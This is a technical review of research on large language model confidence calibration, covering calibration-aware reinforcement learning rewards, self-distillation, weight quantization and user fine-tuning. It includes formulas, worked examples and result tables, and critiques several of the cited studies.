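Only Zhang and colleagues found a large average loss in accuracy. Ma and colleagues report that their correctness-trained model reached 60.4% when it wasn't asked for a confidence. Most of the apparent loss in accuracy from RLCR in their experiment therefore comes from asking for a confidence. The loss was larger on the 2024 AIME questions, from 40.0% to 32.8%, but there are only 30 questions in that set.

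Training details may explain some of the disagreement. Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, while the later papers describe GRPO with it. When a group's responses are all right or all wrong, the RLCR reward varies only with the stated confidence. Bereket and Leskovec studied this situation, so the division could bring back the bias towards extreme values. That would harm calibration more directly than accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

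### The gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues trace the loss of accuracy to a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training would move the model to improve each objective. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Moving probability towards right answers then also moves it towards confident ones, so mean confidence rises, whereas better calibration would require it to fall. With $R$ for correctness and $\phi$ for the confidence of a response, they derive an inner product between the two directions of

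$$-k\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi),$$

where $k$ is positive for an overconfident model. A negative product means that the two objectives pull in opposing directions.

However, the proof treats the target for confidence as fixed, but that target is accuracy, which rises during training. Suppose training moves 0.1 of probability from wrong answers with confidence 0.8 to right answers with confidence 0.9. Mean confidence rises by 0.01, but accuracy rises by 0.1, so the overconfidence gap shrinks by 0.09. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, such a shift cannot raise mean confidence by more than it raises accuracy.

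The interference more plausibly arises because RLCR gives every token in a response the same combined reward. A right answer with confidence 0.5 earns 0.75 instead of nearly 1, so sound reasoning gets less credit because of a poor confidence estimate at the end. Ma and colleagues' decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO) avoids this by separately rewarding the solution tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration.

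On the five mathematics tests, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Removing the separation lowered DCPO's accuracy to 57.3% and raised its ECE to 0.258. This is good evidence that the separation helps, whether or not the proof is sound.

DCPO's calibration reward is also flawed, because it can favor overconfidence. The reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target, which is the average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of right answers in its group. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its attempts at a question and cannot tell which ones. The target is then 0.85 for the right attempts and 0.35 for the wrong ones, and the model earns the most reward on average by always stating 0.85, which is higher than its accuracy. The reward therefore does not guarantee the low ECE found in the experiments.

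### Reasoning and stated confidence

In the survey by Michael and colleagues, reasoning models adjusted their stated confidence to difficulty much better than other models. Damani and colleagues tested one possible reason by asking the same trained models for their confidence with and without a written analysis of what might be wrong. On HotpotQA, the analysis lowered ECE from 0.09 to 0.03 for the RLCR model and from 0.37 to 0.34 for the correctness-trained model. Reasoning about uncertainty helped, but the training reward had a much larger effect.

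Damani and colleagues also summarize two 2025 studies on this question. Yoon and colleagues found that slow, reflective reasoning improves calibration. Mei and colleagues found that introspection can help, but that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident.

One obstacle is that reasoning models rarely state low numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled responses to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, and fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning changes such a habit slowly. If a model states the value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that value earns $u_i$ on average and the overall average reward is $J$, the slope for the logit of that value is

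$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

A value that the model states once in a thousand responses therefore has a slope of at most about 0.001, no matter how well it would score.

After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's confidence still fell less than its accuracy on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 10% lower.

To address this, the researchers added a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model trains on its own responses, but the confidence stated in each is replaced by the average of the model's success rate over 50 attempts and the correctness of that response. The training set has equal numbers of examples for each target value, so it covers the full range of confidence levels evenly. Adding this stage lowered ECE after RLCR from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 and accuracy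 from 65.3% to 67.2%.

### Distillation from a teacher that sees the answer

Developers also train models by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues studied a version where the student and teacher are the same model, but the teacher also receives a demonstration, feedback or the correct solution. The student generates a response from the question alone. The teacher then assigns probabilities to each token of that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

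This works well for the reasoning, but it also passes on a confidence that the student has no basis for. Suppose the student solves 40% of a set of problems and the teacher, with access to the solutions, solves 95%. A stated confidence of 0.95 is calibrated for the teacher but 0.55 too high for the student. Zhang and colleagues prove that the confidence target is biased upwards whenever the extra information raises the teacher's average success above the student's.

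They compared Qwen3-8B before and after two methods, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses demonstrations, and self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which uses feedback.

| | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, before | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 |
| Science, SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 |
| Science, SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 |
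| Tool use, before | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.0 |
| Tool use, SDPO | 66.2% | 97.3% | 31.1 |

Confidence rose in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, including four with OLMo 3 7B, as the theory predicts. Accuracy rose more, so the overconfidence gap narrowed each time, although they write that distillation widens it. On the science questions, for example, SDFT raised confidence by 7.5 points and accuracy by 18.1, which reduced the gap from 58.7 to 48.1.

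The harm is clearer in the ranking of answers by confidence. On tool use, SDFT lowered the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, from 0.396 to 0.085. Ties count as failures in this measure, so the drop mainly indicates that the model now stated the same confidence almost every time. For OLMo, this measure rose from 0.351 to 0.503.

The remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on the reasoning but replaces the confidence target with the student's own success rate over several attempts. With SDFT on tool use, this reduced the gap from 32.0 points to −0.7 and slightly raised accuracy. ECE was still 0.228, because overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others cancel out in the gap but not in ECE. On science, the gap went from 48.1 points to −11.8, so the model became underconfident.

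### Choices that could separate developers' models

Among these choices, the reward has the largest demonstrated effect on stated confidence. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the same Qwen3-8B model ended with an ECE of 0.372 under a correctness reward and 0.139 under RLCR, with accuracies less than a point apart. Two developers starting from the same base model could therefore produce models whose ECE differs by more than 0.2 if only one rewarded calibration. The confidence the model usually states before reinforcement learning would add to the difference, and so would the division in GRPO if the reward scores probabilities.

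The choice between distillation and reinforcement learning could also affect calibration. On science questions, Qwen3-8B was more accurate after SDPO than after GRPO, and its ECE was slightly lower (0.157 against 0.169). But SDPO's ECE was 81% of what it would have been if the model were completely certain of every answer, compared with 66% for GRPO.

The strength of the KL penalty may matter just as much, but these experiments cannot show whether it does. Damani, Ma, Yaldiz and both groups that studied ranking and confidence margins trained without a penalty, which is when theory predicts the most extreme probabilities.

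Rewarding correctness left models' stated confidence too high in experiments by Damani, Ma, Zhang and their colleagues, while a method that targeted confidence made models underconfident on science questions. These results fit Kirgis's suspicion that OpenAI overcorrected in GPT-5.4, although OpenAI has not published the rewards it used.

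## Quantization experiments: what lower numerical precision does to confidence

Many users run quantized open-weight models because 4-bit weights need about a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit weights. Quantization usually happens after post-training and uses no rewards or example responses, so any change in confidence comes from rounding.

### From a rounded weight to a changed confidence

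The simplest method, round-to-nearest, splits the weights into small groups and stores each weight as a whole number of steps. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested a version with 64 weights per group. With $b$ bits, the step size $s$ and the stored number $q$ are

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad q = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right).$$

Four bits allow 16 values of $q$, from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.14, the step is 0.14/7 = 0.02. A weight of 0.053 is 2.65 steps, so the computer stores 3 and the model calculates with 0.06. The error is 0.007 here and can be at most 0.01. With 8 bits, the largest possible error is about 18 times smaller.

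Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. Rounding errors with opposite signs partly cancel, and the remaining error passes through the later layers to the logits. More elaborate methods such as GPTQ run sample text through the model and adjust the rounding to keep each layer's output close to the original.

Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and rounding shifts the margin between their logits by up to 0.5. With a margin of $m$, the model's confidence in the answer that led before rounding is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. If the margin was 2.0, rounding can move that confidence from 0.88 to anywhere between 0.82 and 0.92. If it was 0.2, rounding can move the confidence from 0.55 to anywhere between 0.43 and 0.67, and the model switches to the other answer if the confidence falls below 0.5.

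Such shifts can cause overconfidence even if they go up as often as down. Suppose a calibrated model has a margin of 0.2 on a set of questions, and rounding raises the margin by 0.5 on half of them and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half. On the first half, the model keeps its answer with a confidence of 0.67 and is right 55% of the time. On the second half, it switches to the other answer with a confidence of 0.57 and is right 45% of the time. Mean confidence is now 0.62 and accuracy 0.50. On questions with a margin of 2.0, the same shifts leave mean confidence at 0.87 and accuracy at 0.88.

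The assumption of symmetric shifts has some support. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), compression lowered the margin at about half of the positions where the top two tokens were close.

### The first systematic study

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ to quantize 13 models to 4 bits and tested them on six multiple-choice or yes-or-no benchmarks of common sense, science and reading comprehension. The models were Mistral 7B, LLaMA 7B and several sizes of BLOOM and OPT.

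In these experiments, quantization generally increased calibration error. The largest increase highlighted in the paper was for LLaMA on HellaSwag, where the error rose by 4.1 points from 37.8. Mistral's error rose by 0.8 points on easy science questions and 2.1 on harder ones. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the error fell by 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model and 2.9 for the smallest BLOOM model. Changes in accuracy were also mixed. LLaMA lost 2.0 points on questions about everyday physics, while the largest OPT model gained 0.4 on easy science questions.

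Proskurina and colleagues also report that quantized models became less confident in the correct answer. The table shows their HellaSwag results.

| | Accuracy before | Confidence in the correct answer | Confidence in the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | 46.5% | 46.2% → 45.2% | 96.3% → 96.3% |
| OPT 6.7B | 50.5% | 50.4% → 49.8% | 96.5% → 96.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 61.1% → 59.7% | 96.9% → 96.9% |
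| LLaMA 7B | 56.9% | 56.8% → 53.7% | 96.8% → 96.5% |

These models were nearly certain of every answer, so their average confidence in the correct option was almost the same as their accuracy. The drop therefore mostly reflects more wrong answers. Confidence in the chosen answer, which determines calibration, hardly changed.

Their most durable finding is that confidence changed most where the original model was already unsure. We would expect this from the two cases above, because the same shift in the margin moves a confidence near 0.5 much further than one near 0.9. The pattern could therefore appear even if quantization shifts the margin equally on easy and hard questions. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) later confirmed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that answers with small margins are the most likely to change.

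### Why later studies seem to disagree

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions of five models on five datasets. Most changes in confidence were small, but some at 4 bits were much larger. Llama 2 7B's average confidence fell by 13% on detecting toxic comments and 11% on everyday physics, and Mistral 7B's fell by 10% on HellaSwag. Llama's accuracy on toxic comments also fell, by 14%, so its overconfidence on that task may have hardly changed. Calibration error rose or stayed the same for the two Qwen models but tended to fall for Mistral.

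Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*. They used two methods to quantize three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits. They measured each model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Error in these confidence measures rose in 41 of 48 comparisons.

The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. Half of the 48 comparisons used the Brier score, which also gets worse when accuracy falls. The other half used the average distance between confidence and outcome, which rewards overconfidence. A model that is right 70% of the time has an average distance of 0.42 if it always states 0.7, but 0.30 if it always states 1.

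The largest comparison supports this explanation. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine datasets. Across six methods of quantizing to 4 bits, the Brier score got worse in 78% to 86% of the model-dataset combinations and accuracy in 76% to 85%, but ECE in only 58% to 67%. So 4-bit quantization lowers accuracy fairly consistently, but its effect on calibration alone is less consistent.

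The effect also depends on the model family. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, no measure changed by more than 3% for Mistral, but the Brier score rose by up to 48% for Llama 3.1 and 36% for Qwen2.5. Pretraining data may contribute to this difference. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that quantization often improved calibration in image-text models trained on curated data and worsened it in those trained on noisy web data. The paper suggests that rounding noise reduces overconfidence, but the models trained on curated data started out underconfident, so a general rise in confidence would fit both results better.

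### How many bits are enough

Khan and colleagues varied the number of bits for two small Qwen3 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, using the probabilities of the answer letters.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 16 bits | 49.4% | 0.676 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| 0.6B, 8 bits | 48.7% | 0.670 | 0.183 | 0.683 |
| 0.6B, 6 bits | 51.2% | 0.679 | 0.167 | 0.686 |
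| 0.6B, 4 bits | 35.1% | 0.683 | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| 0.6B, 3 bits | 25.4% | 0.767 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| 1.7B, 16 bits | 67.4% | 0.914 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| 1.7B, 8 bits | 67.0% | 0.910 | 0.240 | 0.778 |
| 1.7B, 6 bits | 68.3% | 0.926 | 0.242 | 0.782 |
| 1.7B, 4 bits | 61.8% | 0.902 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| 1.7B, 3 bits | 26.6% | 0.617 | 0.351 | 0.495 |

Quantization had little effect down to 6 bits. At 4 bits, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 14 points but its confidence did not fall, as the earlier arithmetic would suggest for a model that is often unsure. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.687 to 0.560. The larger model's ECE was 74% of what it would have been under complete certainty at both 16 and 4 bits, so its extra calibration error came from extra mistakes. Better quantization methods than round-to-nearest lose less at 4 bits, so these figures are closer to a worst case.

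### Unchanged averages and changed answers

A quantized model can match the original's accuracy and still give different answers. Dutta and colleagues compared six quantization methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) found that an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B was 49.5% accurate and the original 49.6%, although 5.0% of the copy's answers differed from the original's. A 6-bit copy was 49.8% accurate, but 15.8% of its answers differed from the 8-bit copy's.

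The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain that right answers change less often because they usually have larger margins. In Llama 2 70B, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At these rates, a model that starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If 40% of those 53 become right, it gains 21. Accuracy falls by less than a percentage point, although 83 answers have changed.

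*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proved that a quantized model can match the original's accuracy while getting different questions right. If both models get 60% right, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The effect extends to models that grade other models' responses. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), 4-bit rounding changed 6.4% of a Qwen2.5-7B judge's decisions while its accuracy rose by 0.07 points.

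Average confidence can hide changes in the same way. Yang and colleagues describe a model whose probabilities for two options go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.95 and 0.05. The answer stays the same, but a system that sends uncertain answers to a person for review would no longer send this one.

### Does self-knowledge keep its order across subjects?

A model's confidence may separate right from wrong answers better in one subject than in another. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tests whether the ranking of subjects stays the same after quantization. Cacioli gave Llama 3 8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at roughly 5 bits, and measured token confidence. The table compares AUROC with the M-ratio, a measure from psychology that divides how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by how well the model answers the questions.

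| | AUROC, about 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits | M-ratio, about 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.606 | 1.542 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.615 | 0.470 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 | 1.210 | 0.798 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 | 1.352 | 1.436 |

The four subjects ranked in the same order in both formats when measured by AUROC. For M-ratio, Cacioli reports a rank correlation of zero and concludes that quantization restructures the model's self-knowledge. The ranks in the table give −0.2, but the difference is unimportant with only four subjects. It matters more that only arts moved, from last to first, while science, geography and history kept their order.

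As Cacioli acknowledges, the M-ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it was here. We therefore learn more about the measure than about the model from this experiment. The stable AUROC order is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one model, and at 16 bits history and geography differed by only 0.004.

### Recalibrating a quantized model

A simple correction should be enough if quantization only changes the level of confidence. Khan and T fitted a logistic curve to half of their questions and applied it to the other half. This lowered ECE from 0.181 to 0.032 for the 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the error they removed was already present at 16 bits, so the correction reduced the model's original overconfidence more than any error from rounding.

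Zhong and colleagues instead trained 256 artificial tokens, placed before the prompt, and left the quantized weights unchanged. Error fell in 38 of 48 comparisons. In one test with Mistral, their method had a Brier score of 0.181, against 0.249 for temperature scaling (lower is better). That baseline was very weak, since a confidence of 0.5 for every answer would score 0.25, and a confidence of 65%, the quantized model's accuracy, would score about 0.23. The artificial tokens also raised accuracy in this test from 65% to 75%, which improves the Brier score by itself.

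Rescaling confidence cannot restore a changed answer or a lost ranking. Khan and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy and ranking by asking each question four times with the options in different positions and averaging the probabilities. For the 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B, this raised accuracy from 35% to 48% and AUROC from 0.560 to 0.658, and lowered ECE from 0.332 to 0.087. The model became underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.39 compared with its 48% accuracy.

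Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by changing the sample text that GPTQ uses, so that three quarters of it consisted of questions on which the original model was unsure. On a test of whether a passage contains the answer to a question, the quantized models then made the same decision as the originals 85% of the time, compared with 74% when the sample was ordinary encyclopedia text. Milder mixtures did better on six other benchmarks, so the best sample depends on the intended use.

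A system that declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold can also choose that threshold again after quantization. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), this kept the risk of error below the 0.10 target at 16, 8 and 4 bits, although the share of questions answered varied more.

### Reasoning models and low-precision training

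Rounding errors have more chances to change an answer when a model reasons at length. Dutta and colleagues found that 8-bit and 4-bit quantization changed 12% to 30% of outcomes on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, but only 2% to 4% on trivia. Khan and T cite a 2026 study of reasoning models in which quantization changed next-token probabilities most where the model was already unsure of the next token. No study appears to have tested whether quantization harms the calibration of a reasoning model's final answer or its sampled confidence.

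The calibration studies of language models described here also leave out quantization-aware training, in which a developer simulates the rounding during training so that the model can adapt to it. Proskurina and colleagues noted this gap in 2024, and the later studies still quantized models only after training. A model that has adapted to rounding might keep its accuracy better at 4 bits, but the extra training could itself change its confidence.

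### Quantization compared with post-training

In models of more than a billion parameters, post-training seems to raise ECE more than quantization does, although the two experiments compared here used different questions and models. Both calculated ECE from the probabilities of answer letters. Khan and colleagues found that going from 16 to 4 bits raised it by 0.044 for Qwen3-1.7B, and that going to 8 or 6 bits hardly changed it. In the six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, post-training raised it by 0.131 on average, and by 0.197 for Qwen3 4B. The smallest quantized model is an exception, since 4-bit rounding raised its ECE by 0.150.

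The chat models that Plaut and colleagues ran at 4 bits differed in AUROC by up to 0.158 at similar accuracy. Quantization is unlikely to account for most of that difference, because 4-bit rounding lowered AUROC by only 0.027 in Qwen3-1.7B, and most of the chat models were several times larger.

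## Experiments on downstream fine-tuning: what happens when users adapt a model

Developers post-train a model to be a general assistant, whereas users who fine-tune a released model usually want better results on one task, often with a few thousand examples or fewer. Most of this fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, the same loss as pretraining. The theory gives reason to expect good calibration from this loss only on questions like those in the training data, and only if training stops before the loss on held-out questions starts to rise.

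### Ranking before and after fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score, more than any other experiment described here. The researchers fine-tuned six models: the small, older BART and Flan-T5, Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Qwen2.5 14B. The three tasks were translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and solving mathematics problems (GSM8K). The researchers calculated 12 confidence scores for each answer. Some scores use token probabilities, such as the average log-probability per token. Others measure consistency by comparing three answers generated with parts of the network randomly switched off.

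A translation can be partly right, so ECE does not apply directly. The researchers used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. It discards answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of the rest. The area under that curve is then compared with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards the worst answer:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

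Suppose a model gives four answers which, ranked from most to least confident, are right, wrong, right and wrong. Discarding the least confident answer one at a time gives an average quality of 0.5 with four answers left, 0.67 with three, 0.5 with two and 1 with one, for a mean of 0.67. The oracle's mean is 0.79 and random discarding gives 0.5, so the PRR is 0.57. Halving every confidence would not change the PRR, because it measures only ranking, as AUROC does. A model can therefore be too confident overall without lowering its PRR.

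After fine-tuning, the PRR was lower in 112 combinations (significantly in 43) and higher in 104 (significantly in 47). One extra pass over the training data could lower it by up to 0.290. The researchers conclude that calibration shifts substantially and unpredictably.

The nearly even split comes largely from the signs of the scores. Some scores, such as entropy, rise when a model is less sure, and the researchers did not reverse them. For BART's translations, average token probability showed a gain of 0.209 in ranking and token entropy showed a loss of 0.208, although both reflect the same improvement. In most of the results, five scores move in one direction and seven in the other. By average token probability alone, ranking improved in 13 of the 18 pairs of model and task and worsened in five. If all 12 scores had agreed apart from their signs, there would have been 13 × 7 + 5 × 5 =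 116 apparent losses, close to the 112 reported.

Four of the five losses were in mathematics, where an untuned model is a poor baseline because it may just continue the text instead of attempting the task. One of the paper's tables lists a PRR of exactly zero on GSM8K for BART, Flan-T5 and Llama before training, whichever score is used, as if the models had solved no problems and there was nothing to rank. In the same table, BART and Flan-T5 are still near zero after training, which does not fit the changes of about 0.47 in the main results.

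The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, starting from the model after one epoch (one pass over the data). The PRR fell in 110 combinations, but only two of the falls were significant. When answers were ranked by average token probability, the PRR rose in 15 of 18 pairs. Fine-tuning therefore seems to improve the ranking of answers on the task itself more often than it harms it.

There are exceptions. Fine-tuning on TruthfulQA raised the AUROC of token probability for four models and lowered it for two. The largest fall, from 0.687 to 0.553, was for Qwen2.5 14B, which had started with the best ranking. With the number of training steps fixed, varying the number of examples between 100 and 2,000 also made a significant difference to the PRR in 13 of the 216 combinations.

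The study also reports that the two kinds of score erred in opposite directions between the first epoch and the end of training. Token probability tended towards overconfidence. For Llama on SQuAD, confidence rose while quality fell on 51% of the questions, and the reverse happened on 12%. One reason may be that confidence also reflects how closely a question resembles the training examples, a small but significant effect on SQuAD and GSM8K. The consistency score tended towards underconfidence, with confidence falling as quality rose. This second result is doubtful because the score is a variance between answers, so a lower value means more agreement. The researchers do not mention reversing its sign here. If they did not, a model that became both better and more consistent would count as underconfident.

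### Training on what the model already knows

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) study the level of confidence. They asked Llama 3 8B each training question from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with ten different prompts. They counted a question as known if the model's most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and as unknown if the model never got it right, even in random samples. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known questions.

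ECE rose with the share of known questions used in training, both on OpenBookQA and on two tests outside the training data, while accuracy showed no clear trend. When the model trained only on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising. By step 600, average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown questions. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern for ECE in three other models and with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

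The selection of training examples probably explains much of this. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with confidence 0.7, and a researcher trains it only on the 700 it got right. The loss on those questions is lowest at a confidence of 1, so training pushes the model toward certainty, though it will still get many similar new questions wrong. Training on the 300 it got wrong lowers its confidence instead. Ordinary datasets contain both kinds of question, and a random mixture gave an ECE between those from the two selected sets.

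Deleting known questions is an unreliable remedy. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead developed CogCalib, which keeps all the examples. If the loss on an example is below a threshold, CogCalib treats the example as known and adds a penalty on high confidence, such as label smoothing. Other examples get the ordinary loss. Applying the penalty to every example lowered accuracy, because it interfered with learning new material.

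The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with label smoothing as the penalty. Winogrande tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns. The two rows use training sets of 580 and 2,258 examples.

| | Accuracy, standard tuning | ECE, standard tuning | ECE if always certain | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 0.112 | 0.152 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% | 0.165 | 0.186 | 0.123 | 0.048 |
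| Winogrande, small | 78.0% | 0.205 | 0.220 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| Winogrande, medium | 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.077 | 0.020 |

After standard fine-tuning, the model was almost completely certain of its answers. On OpenBookQA, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 74% of what it would have been if the model were completely certain of every answer. On the other tasks, it was 89% to 96%. CogCalib removed most of this error without reducing accuracy. Temperature scaling removed surprisingly little, given that adjusting a single constant can lower average confidence to match accuracy, so the comparison may overstate CogCalib's advantage. The results also do not include the untuned model, so they do not show how much of the overconfidence was caused by fine-tuning.

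A temperature fitted on the user's own task can worsen calibration on other tasks. After one round of fine-tuning on open-ended questions, applying the best temperature for those questions to OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, raised ECE from 0.127 to 0.407. Free-text answers and multiple-choice letters have very different probabilities, so a temperature that works for one may not work for the other.

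### Learning new facts

Teaching a model new facts can harm its calibration. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors, then measured its stated confidence on TruthfulQA, which is unrelated to them. Standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points, or 0.147 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

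They attribute such side effects to forgetting, and they derive a limit on how much a model can forget in one training step. A step moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient, and a small move can raise the loss on old tasks only in proportion to its size. The gradient is itself at most proportional to the square root of the current training loss $L$. For small steps, this gives

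$$\text{increase in old-task loss} \;\le\; C\,\eta\sqrt{L}$$

for some constant $C$. Their method, FINCH, keeps the right-hand side constant by making the learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$. A batch of examples with a loss of 4 therefore gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. The model takes small steps while the material is unfamiliar and larger ones as it learns.

Prashant and colleagues tested this on the invented authors, on chemistry questions and on following instructions in Galician. The table shows changes from the untuned model, in points. For the Brier score, a positive change is worse.

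| | TruthfulQA accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| New facts, standard | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| New facts, LoRA | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| New facts, FINCH | −2.6 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry, standard | −5.9 | +1.4 |
| Chemistry, LoRA | −0.6 | +5.2 |
| Chemistry, FINCH | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| Galician, standard | −7.8 | +6.2 |
| Galician, LoRA | −10.7 | +12.7 |
| Galician, FINCH | −4.0 | +3.3 |

FINCH learned the new facts about as well as standard fine-tuning (83.3% accuracy against 83.5%), and the Brier score rose by 9.1 points instead of 14.7. But lost accuracy alone raises the Brier score. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a wrong answer adds 0.80 more than a right one, so the fall in accuracy would account for about 11 of the 14.7 points under standard fine-tuning but only about 2 of the 9.1 under FINCH. That leaves about 4 points unexplained under standard fine-tuning and about 7 under FINCH. This estimate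 is rough because the researchers measured accuracy separately from stated confidence, but it suggests that the adaptive learning rate protected the model's knowledge much better than its calibration. On chemistry, FINCH had better accuracy than standard fine-tuning but a worse Brier score.

These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who measured token confidence mainly on questions similar to the training data. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar material can limit a model's confidence on the new task while damaging its knowledge and stated confidence on other subjects.

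### LoRA and small datasets

Many users fine-tune with LoRA, which trains only added weights. In Zhu and colleagues' instruction-tuning experiments, this limited the damage to calibration. In the table above, however, LoRA raised the Brier score at least as much as standard fine-tuning in all three settings.

In Wang and colleagues' ARC-Challenge results, Llama 3 8B had a lower ECE with LoRA (0.165) than with full fine-tuning (0.298) because it made fewer mistakes. Its accuracy was 81.4% with LoRA and 66.8% with full fine-tuning. A model that was always completely certain would have an ECE equal to its error rate. The two models' ECEs were 89% and 90% of that level, so they were about equally miscalibrated for their accuracy.

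Experiments on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller text model, gave conflicting results. *HypeLoRA* (2026) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning were about equally well calibrated on a collection of language tasks. Freezing half of LoRA's added weights lowered ECE further but also reduced accuracy. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA had an ECE of about 0.15 on an inference task, compared with 0.018 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's average confidence was 0.80 or lower, while full fine-tuning's was 0.96, so LoRA's calibration error was probably underconfidence. The error was largest on examples whose labels human annotators disagreed about.

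Full fine-tuning also does not restore a confidence signal that LoRA fails to provide. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) tested this with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Full fine-tuning did not detectably improve the ranking of answers, and ECE stayed above 0.50 in every combination. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore has no consistent effect on calibration, and differences in ECE partly reflect how well each method learned the task.

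The same is true of dataset size in the Winogrande results. ECE fell from 0.205 after training on 580 examples to 0.148 after 2,258 because the extra examples made the model more accurate. They did not make it better at identifying its remaining mistakes, and its confidence rose slightly, from 93% to 95%.

### Bayesian adapters

Ordinary LoRA learns one value for each added weight, even if a small dataset would fit many other values nearly as well. A Bayesian adapter learns a distribution over the added weights. To answer a question, it can draw $M$ sets of weights $\theta_m$ and average their probabilities:

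$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

If three draws give an answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the confidence in that answer is their average, 0.75. Confidence falls where the data allow the draws to disagree.

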